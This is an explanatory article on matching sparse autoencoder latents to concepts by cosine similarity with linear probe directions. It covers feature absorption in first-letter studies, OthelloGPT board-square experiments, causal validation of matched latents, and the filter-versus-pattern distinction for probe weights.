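# Matching sparse autoencoder latents to concepts by cosine similarity with linear probes

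## What does it mean to match a latent to a probe direction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into many simpler components. These components are called latents, and together they form the SAE's dictionary. Nobody chooses beforehand what each latent will stand for. Some respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as words that begin with a certain letter, while others are hard to describe briefly.

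People who use SAEs often want to know which concepts on a predefined list have a latent in the dictionary. A concept here is any property that people can label in the data, such as "this word starts with S", "this review is positive" or "this statement is true". Inspecting sixteen thousand latents one at a time takes too long, so a common shortcut is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each concept and find the latent whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the probe's. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the highest cosine similarity in the dictionary is large enough, the concept counts as present.

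### Activations, directions and latents

At each layer and each position in its input, a network holds a vector of $n$ numbers, its activation $a$. The matching method depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If this holds for "starts with S", the activations for "snake" and "short" share a component along one fixed direction, and the activation for "dog" lacks it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a central conjecture of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs.

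A network can hold many more such directions than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly and only a few concepts are present at once. This overlap, called superposition, makes individual neurons hard to interpret. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives this as the reason for needing a technique such as the SAE.

An SAE processes an activation in two stages. The encoder first computes how strongly each latent $i$ fires:

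$$f_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot a + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the latent's encoder vector, $b_i$ is its bias, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that turns most of the results into zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that did fire:

$$\hat{a} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each firing latent adds its decoder vector $d_i$, multiplied by the strength $f_i$, to a constant vector $c$. Training adjusts all of these quantities so that $\hat{a}$ comes close to $a$ while few latents fire. The function $\sigma$ can be a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, TopK, which keeps only the $K$ largest values, or JumpReLU, which zeroes anything below a threshold that training sets separately for each latent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used JumpReLU for a public collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 language models. These SAEs have between 16,000 and a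 million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time.

A latent therefore has an encoder vector, which helps determine when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is what it contributes when it fires. McDougall and colleagues start training with the two pointing the same way and then let them diverge, so it matters which one is compared with the probe. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as the pair of encoder and decoder components and keeps the word "feature" for the property that a latent may or may not capture. Earlier papers often use "feature" for both, which is awkward when the comparison is meant to test whether a latent captures a property.

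### From labelled data to a match

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a concept. Most use logistic regression, which gives each activation a score and converts the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + \beta)}}$$

Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ and the bias $\beta$ to make the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The probe classifies an activation $a$ as positive when $w \cdot a + \beta$ is above zero. Multiplying $w$ and $\beta$ by the same positive number changes how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, but doesn't change any classification. Researchers therefore usually ignore the length of $w$ and use its direction, called the probe direction, to represent the concept.

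The encoder half of a latent has the same form as the probe: an inner product with the activation, plus a bias, followed by a cutoff. A ReLU latent whose encoder vector and bias were $w$ and $\beta$ multiplied by some positive number would fire on exactly the activations that the probe classifies as positive. Real latents never agree with a probe that closely. The matching procedure sets the biases aside and looks only at direction:

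1. Collect examples with and without the concept, label them, and record the network's activation for each at the layer where the SAE operates.
2. Train the probe on most of the examples.
3. Check its accuracy on the examples left out of training.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the probe direction and the vector of every latent in the dictionary.
5. Take the latent with the highest cosine as the candidate.
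6. Compare that cosine with a match threshold, and count the concept as present if the cosine exceeds it.

Chanin and colleagues carried out the first five steps for the 26 letters of the alphabet. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and took the activation at that word. They trained the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder vector had the highest cosine similarity with the probe.

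This work often uses two measures of accuracy, F1 and AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases caught). A classifier with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the cutoff between positive and negative. The two measures gave different results in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations whose true concepts are known. Its probes for 4,096 concepts reached a mean AUROC of 0.9999 but a mean F1 of 0.974, even after a search through 499 cutoffs for each probe. The best SAE on the benchmark reached an F1 of about 0.88.

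The rest of the procedure depends on checking the probe on held-out data. If a probe has only memorised its training examples, its direction is mostly noise, and we can learn nothing about the dictionary from a low cosine with every latent. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the concept can be decoded from the activations. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a network for particle-physics data, reports a linear probe that predicted the error in a reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925. No single latent passed the study's validation criteria for that property. The probe could combine all 256 dimensions of the representation, while each latent was evaluated on its own.

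### A worked example

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose the activations have three dimensions, the probe direction is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and the dictionary contains three latents.

| Latent vector | Inner product with probe | Length of latent vector | Cosine |
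|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 / 5 = 0.60 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 1.41 | 4 / 7.07 = 0.57 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 14 | 3 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |

The third latent is the candidate, at an angle of about 21 degrees to the probe. For the same SAE and probe, the concept counts as present in the dictionary with a match threshold of 0.90 and absent with a threshold of 0.95.

The table also shows why cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths. The inner product alone would rank (0, 1, 1) above (1, 0, 0) only because (0, 1, 1) is longer.

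The example is misleading because it has only three dimensions. The typical cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 in three dimensions, so the first two latents are no closer to the probe than random directions typically are. In 2,500 dimensions, a more realistic size for a language model, the typical cosine is about 0.02. A cosine of 0.60 would then be very unlikely to arise by chance, but that alone would not make the latent a match.

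### Why researchers compare weights

Once the probe exists, the search uses only weights, without running the language model again or recording when each latent fires. One matrix-vector multiplication gives the cosines for a whole dictionary, and the same probe works for every SAE at the same point in the network. This is useful to anyone who, like Chanin and colleagues, wants to examine hundreds of SAEs.

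The alternatives all need the latents' activations. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, scores every latent by how well its firing separates positive from negative examples, trying several cutoffs for each. *SPARC* (2025) fits one-dimensional logistic probes to individual latents across 432 image-classification tasks. Chanin and colleagues also trained a probe on the latents' activations, with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, and kept the latent with the largest positive weight. This gave nearly identical results to cosine similarity, which they chose because it was simpler and took less computation.

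*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also uses cosine similarity to save compute. It compares the latents of two SAEs by the cosine of their decoder vectors, whereas earlier work compared their activations. For pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between the two measures was 0.87. This agreement is reassuring, but it was measured on two particular SAEs trained on GPT-2. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that it isn't guaranteed in general, because two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire on the same input.

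Weights also leave out how often and how strongly a latent fires. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked 16,384 latents by the size of the inner product between each decoder vector and a probe for true statements, a score they describe as activation-free. Removing the contributions of the top 16 latents changed the model's true-or-false answer on 6.1% of statements. Removing those of 16 latents selected by a method that also took firing strength into account changed 17.6% of answers. Only three latents were in both sets. A high rank showed that a latent would move the probe's score if it fired, but not that it did much in the model.

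### Ranking latents and deciding on a match

The procedure uses cosine similarity first to rank the latents and then to decide whether the top one is a good enough match. Ranking requires only that the right latent score higher than the others. Some latent always ranks first, even if nothing in the dictionary resembles the concept, so the decision needs a standard from outside the ranking.

The ranking by cosine is often clear. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues found one or two latents whose cosine with the probe was clearly separated from the rest, and they expected any reasonable method to pick the same ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ranked latents by several statistics of how differently they fired on contrasting texts, and compared the latents' decoder vectors with probe directions for concepts such as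 positive sentiment. The rankings broadly agreed. The latents with the highest cosines were consistently near the top of the statistical rankings, but the agreement was looser further down, and several latents with poor statistical scores still had high cosines.

Deciding whether a latent matches a probe is harder, because it isn't obvious how to interpret cosines between "unrelated" and "identical". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares probes with one another, interprets a cosine near 1 as the same direction up to scale, and values well below 1 as different directions. This is geometrically correct, but a latent can point in a different direction from the probe and still detect much the same thing. The best latent that Chanin and colleagues found for "starts with S" in one SAE had an F1 of 0.81, but its decoder vector had a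 cosine of only about 0.6 with the probe. Anyone using a threshold of 0.90 would have concluded that the SAE had no latent for the concept.

Cosines can fall in this middle range even when the true concept directions are known. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) includes an experiment on synthetic activations with five planted concept directions, including speed and direction of motion. A statistical test flagged eight latents of an SAE as carrying these concepts. Each latent's highest cosine with any planted direction was between 0.57 and 0.76, apparently because each mixed one main concept with smaller amounts of others. A match threshold of 0.5 would accept all eight latents and one of 0.8 would reject them all, and published thresholds vary widely enough for such differences to matter.

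One option is to rank latents by cosine similarity and use another measure to decide whether the top one matches. Chanin and colleagues largely did this. They found the candidate by cosine similarity, then judged it by its precision, recall and F1 on test data. Elsewhere in their study they used a cosine cutoff of 0.025, but only to discard latents plainly unrelated to the probe before running tests that took more compute.

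Testing a latent on data still requires a threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) accepts a latent as representing a concept if its F1 exceeds a baseline by a fixed margin, where the baseline depends on how common the concept is. The authors call their threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and expect latents just below it to still be meaningfully correlated with the concept.

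## Does the latent closest to the probe represent the concept?

Two experiments from 2024 tested the matching procedure on concepts that linear probes could detect reliably, one with the first letters of words and the other with the squares of an Othello board. In both, the best latents detected the concepts less well than the probes did. The Othello experiment also started an argument about whether the latents' weaker performance counts against the SAE.

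### The first-letter study

First letters make a convenient test because a program can label every word correctly and the concept is unambiguous. Chanin and colleagues used only tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input) made of English letters. Each prompt gave the model a few solved examples and then a new one. It might state that "tartan" starts with T and "mirth" starts with M, then leave the first letter of "dog" blank.

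The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They covered every layer of Gemma-2-2B and differed in L0, the number of latents active at a time. The search by encoder cosine produced 26 "first-letter" latents for each SAE.

No SAE's latents matched the probes' F1. The kind of error depended on L0, the number of active latents. At low L0, the first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while at high L0 they caught most of the right words but also fired on wrong ones. The best average F1 came at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

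Even when the latent closest to the probe had a low F1, it was probably the best latent available, but it was a worse detector than the probe. A sparse probe on the latents' activations picked latents with nearly the same average F1 as those picked by cosine similarity, at every layer from 0 to 9 and every L0. These averages could hide disagreements over individual letters, but such disagreements are unlikely where one latent is clearly ahead of the rest.

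For some letters, the best available latent covered only part of the concept. In one SAE at layer 0, two latents stood out for the letter L, one firing on tokens that began with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that began with a capital "L". Letting a probe use two latents instead of one raised its F1 by about 0.08 for L and barely changed it for N. This is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a general concept among several narrower latents. Chanin and colleagues consider it fairly harmless because both halves are easy to find and describe, but a search for the single closest latent finds only one of them.

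The matched latents also somewhat influenced what the model wrote. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its average strength. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often made the model give the new letter, though some words changed completely and others not at all.

### Why the "starts with S" latent misses "short"

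A latent can seem to represent a concept and still miss some cases of it. In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510, which has an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S", fires on most tokens that begin with S. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Anyone who inspected a sample of the tokens it fires on would probably conclude that it tracks the letter.

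On "short", a different latent fires. Latent 1085 responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on the words it responds to. What a latent adds to the reconstruction along the probe direction is

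$$f_i \, \lVert d_i \rVert \cos(d_i, w)$$

where $f_i$ is the strength at which it fires. A fifth of the cosine at five times the strength gives the same contribution, if the two decoder vectors have the same length. On this word, latent 1085 supplies as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 supplies elsewhere.

Two ablations, experiments that remove a component and measure what changes, confirmed that the model uses this contribution. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction and repeated the experiment, the large effect disappeared. So the information that "short" starts with S had passed through the small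 component that latent 1085 shares with the probe, not through whatever else the latent encodes about the word.

This is absorption, in which a general latent is inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent includes the general latent's direction. It would explain why the letter-swapping experiment left some words unchanged, because switching off the "starts with S" latent can't affect a word on which it was already inactive.

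Chanin and colleagues estimated how common absorption is from words that the probe classified correctly but all the main latents for the letter missed. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and at least a slightly positive cosine similarity with the probe. The rates are likely too low, because this count excludes cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent still fires weakly. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

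Latent 6510 had the highest cosine with the probe and detected S-words best, so no reasonable search would have preferred latent 1085. Yet a researcher who used latent 6510 as a stand-in for the concept, for instance to monitor when the model registers an S-word, would miss "short" every time, and the latent's cosine would not show this. Chanin and colleagues drew the same conclusion for more serious uses, such as latents meant to track bias or deception.

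### Board squares in OthelloGPT

The slightly older Othello experiment used OthelloGPT, a small language model trained to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. Earlier researchers had found that its activations encode the state of the board, which the transcripts never show directly. The board is a good test for SAEs because its concepts are clear and fixed in number, and linear probes can find them.

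The 2024 report trained a version with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations on 640,000 games of random moves. A probe at layer 6 classified each of the 64 squares as empty, occupied by the player about to move, or occupied by the opponent. Each state's direction was its weight vector minus the average of the other two, which gave 192 probe directions in total. All but 12 separated their state from the other two with an AUROC above 0.9. The 12 exceptions belonged to the four central squares, which hold pieces from the start of the game. Excluding these left 180 concepts for the SAE to find.

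The SAE had 1,024 latents with tied weights, so each latent used the same vector for encoding and decoding. For 9 of the 180 concepts, at least one latent had an AUROC above 0.9. All nine concerned whether a square was empty. The best latent for the owner of a piece reached 0.86, on a corner square, where a piece can never change colour. Away from the corners, the best was 0.83. Ten SAEs trained from different random starting points found much the same kinds of squares.

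For each of the 192 probe directions, the author then computed the highest cosine similarity with any latent. They judged the latents relatively close to the probes, though not perfectly aligned. They thought a cosine similarity of 0.6 was high enough for a latent to be an almost perfect classifier, so the imperfect alignment didn't trouble them. Measured by AUROC, however, the same dictionary lacked 95% of the concepts.

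One of the author's examples suggests how both results can hold. Among latents that were close to a probe but classified badly, the author found one that seemed to fire when five adjacent squares in a column, F2 to F6, were all white. Suppose the directions for the five squares are at right angles to each other and equally long, and the latent points along their sum. Its cosine with each of the five probes is then $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, about ten times the typical cosine between random directions in 512 dimensions. A latent for two squares together would have a cosine of 0.71 with each. Such a latent looks like a fair match for "F4 is white" but doesn't fire on most boards where F4 is white.

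AUROC heavily penalizes a latent for failing to fire on positive cases, at least when the score is the latent's firing strength. Even if the latent never fires on negative cases, the positive cases it misses tie with the negatives at zero, and each tie counts as half. Such a latent has to fire on 80% of the positive cases to reach an AUROC of 0.9, and would score only 0.75 if it fired on half of them.

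Readers suggested trying earlier layers and giving each latent separate encoder and decoder vectors. Moving to layer 3 raised the count to about 30 of the 180 concepts, and using separate vectors raised it to 33. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the layer, and the final count is still only 18% of the concepts.

### Which concepts should an SAE recover?

Joseph Bloom, who later co-authored the first-letter study, questioned the premise of the Othello experiment in a comment on the report. Apart from "this square is a legal move", he saw no clear reason why latents should classify the board the way probes do, though he knew that many people expected SAEs to recover the probe directions. Researchers can't choose which concepts an SAE will use to describe the activations, as they can when they train a probe.

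His main argument was that training rewards an SAE for using few latents at a time, and one latent for a combination of concepts can replace several. Suppose that the network represents A, and that A always occurs with either B or C. The SAE can have one latent for "A and B", another for "A and C", and none for A alone. On an Othello board, one latent for a run of five white squares can replace five latents for single squares. Bloom pointed out that, if this is right, small groups of latents should detect the state of a square well even where no single latent does, and he proposed testing this with sparse probes.

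The author agreed that one doesn't get to choose the concepts, and said this made the result interesting. A network might have one description that people understand and another that is alien to them, so an SAE could find many interpretable latents and still miss the description people were looking for. The author worried that the same might happen with a far more capable system. They presented OthelloGPT as a single counterexample to the inference that if a network has a human-understandable description and an SAE finds interpretable latents in it, then the SAE has found that description.

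Other commenters wondered whether flaws in the experiment explained the result. The author's OthelloGPT predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original model, and one commenter thought the SAE was undertrained. Model quality probably doesn't explain the result, because a separate team reported very similar findings from SAEs trained on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT with several dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties.

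Two other comments supported Bloom's view. A researcher who had trained similar SAEs on the original model rarely found latents for single squares in the late layers, where latents more often represented combinations of neighbouring squares. Latents for single squares were more common in the middle layers. Another commenter reported that the network mainly uses its board representation in the middle layers, although probe accuracy keeps rising with depth. If so, the probes at layer 6 were detecting information that the network had largely finished using, and an SAE was less likely to learn separate latents for it.

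*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that help to separate the two sides of this argument. It treats a concept as a set of examples and compares that set with the inputs on which a latent fires. A latent detects a concept if it fires on practically every example of it, and separates the concept if it also doesn't fire on anything else. By these definitions, latent 6510 doesn't even detect "starts with S". But the inputs that activate a latent are themselves a concept in this sense, whether or not people have a word for it. A latent for a run of white squares therefore represents a concept quite exactly, even though that concept isn't on the list.

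They also prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept whenever a flat boundary divides the positive activations from the negative ones. A perfect linear probe provides such a boundary, so the Othello SAE could in principle have had a good latent for nearly every concept the probes detected, but training didn't produce the necessary encoder weights.

The probe may also be more specialised than the latent closest to it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares a probe for whether a question can be answered with the latents that best detect this. It describes the cosines as weak evidence that probes learn specialised directions, which a combination of more general latents can reproduce. If so, we should not expect any single latent to be very close to the probe, and a modest highest cosine would be little evidence about whether the dictionary covers the concept.

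### Other ways of choosing the latent

Most work that selects latents for a concept doesn't use a probe direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a common alternative, which picks the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. A classifier trained on those few latents then detects the concept. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the same selection rule but notes that adjusting for each latent's mean activation would be more robust.

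For example, a latent that averages 100 on positive examples and 90 on negative ones has a difference of 10. A latent that always fires at 2 on positive examples and never on negative ones has a difference of only 2, though it separates the classes perfectly. Cosine similarity avoids this bias because it ignores activation strength, but that also has a drawback, as latent 1085 showed.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the top latents in such rankings are the most useful for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding selected decoder vectors to its activations. They kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from the next 100 in the ranking. Some of these partly random sets steered better than the top 100. They then added latents whose vectors resembled those of the top-ranked ones, hypothesizing that feature splitting had spread the concept across similar latents.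 This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, but by at most 4.5 percentage points and sometimes by almost nothing.

Liu and colleagues also take the high probe cosines of the top-ranked latents as a sign that cosine similarity predicts steering effect. This evidence is indirect, because they plot cosine against statistical rank rather than against each latent's measured effect. The steering results do support the conclusion from the letter L example that the closest latent is often one of several that share a concept.

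### Close matches that don't fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) is the most direct test of cosine matching so far. For each concept, Bal took the latent whose decoder vector was closest to the concept's direction, then checked whether it fired when the concept was present and what happened after removing that latent.

The first part used a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The true directions are known, so no probe is needed. Bal trained two SAEs with 128 latents each, one good and one deliberately poor. In the good SAE, each of the 22 features had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90 to its true direction, but two of those latents, both with cosines above 0.999, never fired on the feature they matched.

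The cause was that Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so a latent at −0.9997 counted as an almost perfect match. The network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair, which fired for one feature and never for the other. A search for the highest signed cosine, like the one in the first-letter study, would have ranked the latent at −0.9997 last. These cases are a strong reason to keep the sign, but only weak evidence against cosine matching in general.

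The poor SAE is more troubling because, in Bal's first run, the closest latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features. This count includes closest latents regardless of their cosine. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above 0.90, at 0.92, although the abstract describes them all as passing that standard. TopK seems to have selected other latents instead of that one. In a later run, cosine predicted the effect of removing a latent much worse in the poor SAE, where checking matters more, than in the good one, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.86.

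Bal then examined a public SAE for GPT-2-small using 83 concepts, among them astronomy, cryptography, law and beekeeping. This time, each concept direction was the difference between the means of eight positive and eight negative prompts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, again ignoring the sign. One of those seven latents never fired on its concept, but seven latents are too few to estimate how often this happens.

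A single latent, number 14149, was the closest to eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. Two other latents were closest to five concepts each. One latent can't plausibly represent both astronomy and law, so here even the ranking failed to find a meaningful candidate. The concept directions may be at fault. Sixteen prompts give a noisy estimate, and when Bal added concepts whose prompts all followed one template, more concepts shared the same closest latent. Bal leaves open whether the latent responds to many topics or the directions share something irrelevant to the concepts.

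The ranking worked in the first-letter study, where the probes had plenty of labelled data, had passed a test on held-out words, and usually had one latent far closer than the rest. It was unreliable on GPT-2-small, where the directions came from a handful of prompts and the top latent was often a poor match. A method that assigns each latent to only one concept would miss Bal's shared latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a benchmark that matches directions one-to-one in this way. The benchmark also gives a separate F1 score for how accurately the latents fire, so a dictionary can match directions well but still detect concepts badly.

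Even a latent that points in the right direction and activates on the right inputs may have little effect on the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent ranked first by a statistical measure barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, removing sets of latents chosen by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the output had larger effects than removing sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

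Those coefficients are regression slopes rather than cosines, but the paper's theoretical argument is broader. Examples of natural text show only how the output varies with the activations that occur in them. If an intervention pushes an activation along a direction that doesn't vary across those examples, no statistic computed from them can determine the result. The same objection applies to the cosine between an SAE's fixed weights and a probe trained on such examples.

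How much more testing a latent needs therefore depends on how it will be used. Bal recommends first checking whether the latent fires on the positive examples, which takes a single pass through the encoder, and then testing removal and steering, which take more compute. The first check would have caught every silent match in Bal's experiments. However, a latent that fires on everything would also pass it, so it is useful to run the negative examples too, which takes little extra compute and measures the latent's precision.

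## What does a probe's weight vector point at?

The first-letter and Othello studies took a concept's direction from the weights of trained probes, while Bal's GPT-2 experiment used the difference between the means of positive and negative examples. In language models, these two vectors can be more than 70 degrees apart for the same concept, even when the probe works well.

### Filters and patterns

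The problem is well known in brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on recordings from many electrodes and want to know which electrodes pick up a particular mental process. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a minimal example. One electrode records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The two weights are equally large even though the second electrode records none of the signal, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate the signal could operate in the wrong place.

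Haufe and colleagues call a weight vector like (1, −1) a filter, because it extracts the signal from the data while cancelling noise. They call the vector (1, 0) the signal's activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement and with which sign.

The same distinction applies to a network's activations. Suppose that a concept is present with strength $s$ and contributes to the activation $a$ along a fixed pattern $p$:

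$$a = s\,p + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise, meaning everything in the activation that is unrelated to the concept, including other concepts. A filter $w$ works in the opposite direction and estimates the strength from the activation:

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot a$$

A good filter gives a large output for the signal and a small one for the noise. If only the signal mattered, the best filter would be the pattern itself. But to suppress the noise, the filter has to be more nearly perpendicular to the strongest noise directions. When those directions overlap with the pattern, the filter can't both match the pattern and fully suppress the noise. This is why Haufe and colleagues warn against interpreting individual weights. A weight can be zero in a dimension that carries the signal or large in one that doesn't, and its sign can be the opposite of the signal's effect.

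Filters and patterns also have different uses. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) illustrates this with image networks. One can find which parts of an image contain a boat by taking the inner product of each part's activation with the filter, and find how the network's prediction depends on the boat by moving the activation along the pattern and observing the output. A latent's encoder vector is used much like the filter, and its decoder vector much like the pattern.

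### The covariance formulas

Both vectors can be computed from the means and covariances of labelled activations. Let $\delta$ be the difference of means and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each dimension varies among examples with the same label and how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. The optimal linear filter is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This is the weight vector of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two classes. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives it for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance, a case where no other classifier makes fewer errors.

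To get from a filter to its pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply by $C$, the covariance of all the data regardless of label:

$$p = \frac{C w}{w^\top C w}$$

Each entry of $Cw$ is the covariance between one dimension of the activation and the filter's output, so the pattern shows how each dimension changes as the output rises. The denominator is the variance of the output and affects only the pattern's length. They prove this is the only pattern that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the filter's output.

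For the optimal filter, the pattern turns out to be the difference of means. If a fraction $\pi$ of the examples are positive, the covariance of all the data is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the classes:

$$C = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

Multiplying this by $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ gives

$$C w = \bigl(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\cdot w\bigr)\,\delta$$

The factor in brackets is positive, so $Cw$ points in the same direction as $\delta$. A researcher can therefore find the pattern by subtracting one mean from the other, without training a classifier.

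This result is exact only for the optimal filter. Many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. For linear discriminant analysis, this changes the filter to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. As the penalty grows, the filter turns towards the difference of means, while the pattern computed from it turns away from that difference and towards $C\delta$. Logistic regression has the same optimum as linear discriminant analysis when the classes are normal with equal covariance, but real activations may not satisfy those assumptions. We therefore have to measure whether a trained probe's pattern agrees with the difference of means.

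### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that the difference of means is (1, 0), so the concept raises the first dimension by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Within each class, both dimensions have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The filter is then

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

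The second dimension contains no information about the concept on its own, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. The best guess for the noise in the first dimension is 0.9 times the noise in the second. Subtracting this guess removes 81% of the noise variance and none of the signal. Statisticians call such a dimension a suppressor variable.

The table compares three directions for reading the activations. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) along a direction is the gap between the class means divided by the standard deviation within the classes. For normally distributed classes, the AUROC is $\Phi(\text{SNR}/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

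| Direction | Gap | Spread | SNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| (0, 1), the second dimension alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, −0.9), the filter | 1 | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

The cosine similarity between the filter and the pattern is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.9^2}$, or 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. Projecting onto the filter gives an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the pattern, which is the direction in which the concept moves the activations. The covariance formula recovers the pattern's direction from the filter. With equally many positive and negative examples, $C$ equals $\Sigma$ except that its top left entry is 1.25, so $C$ times (1, −0.9) is (0.44, 0), which points along the first axis, as the pattern does.

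*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the general form of this example. If the two dimensions have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the filter is proportional to $(1, -c\,s_1/s_2)$. Its cosine with the pattern is therefore

$$\cos(w, p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The cosine between the filter and the pattern can't fall below 0.71 when the two dimensions have equal spreads. It can come arbitrarily close to zero when the spreads differ, because a suppressor with a small spread needs a large weight to cancel noise with a large spread. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, the filter is proportional to (1, 2), so the useless dimension has twice the weight of the useful one, and the cosine is 0.45.

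A weight can also have the opposite sign to the concept's effect on that dimension. If the concept in the worked example also raised the second dimension by 0.5, the filter would be proportional to (0.55, −0.40). The second weight would be negative even though the concept raises the second dimension.

In more dimensions, the largest possible angle between a filter and its pattern depends on how unequal the variance is across directions. If the largest variance in any direction is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine between the two vectors is at least $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, by the Kantorovich inequality. This bound is 0.94 when $\kappa$ is 2 but only 0.20 when $\kappa$ is 100. The vectors are guaranteed to point the same way only if the variance is the same in every direction.

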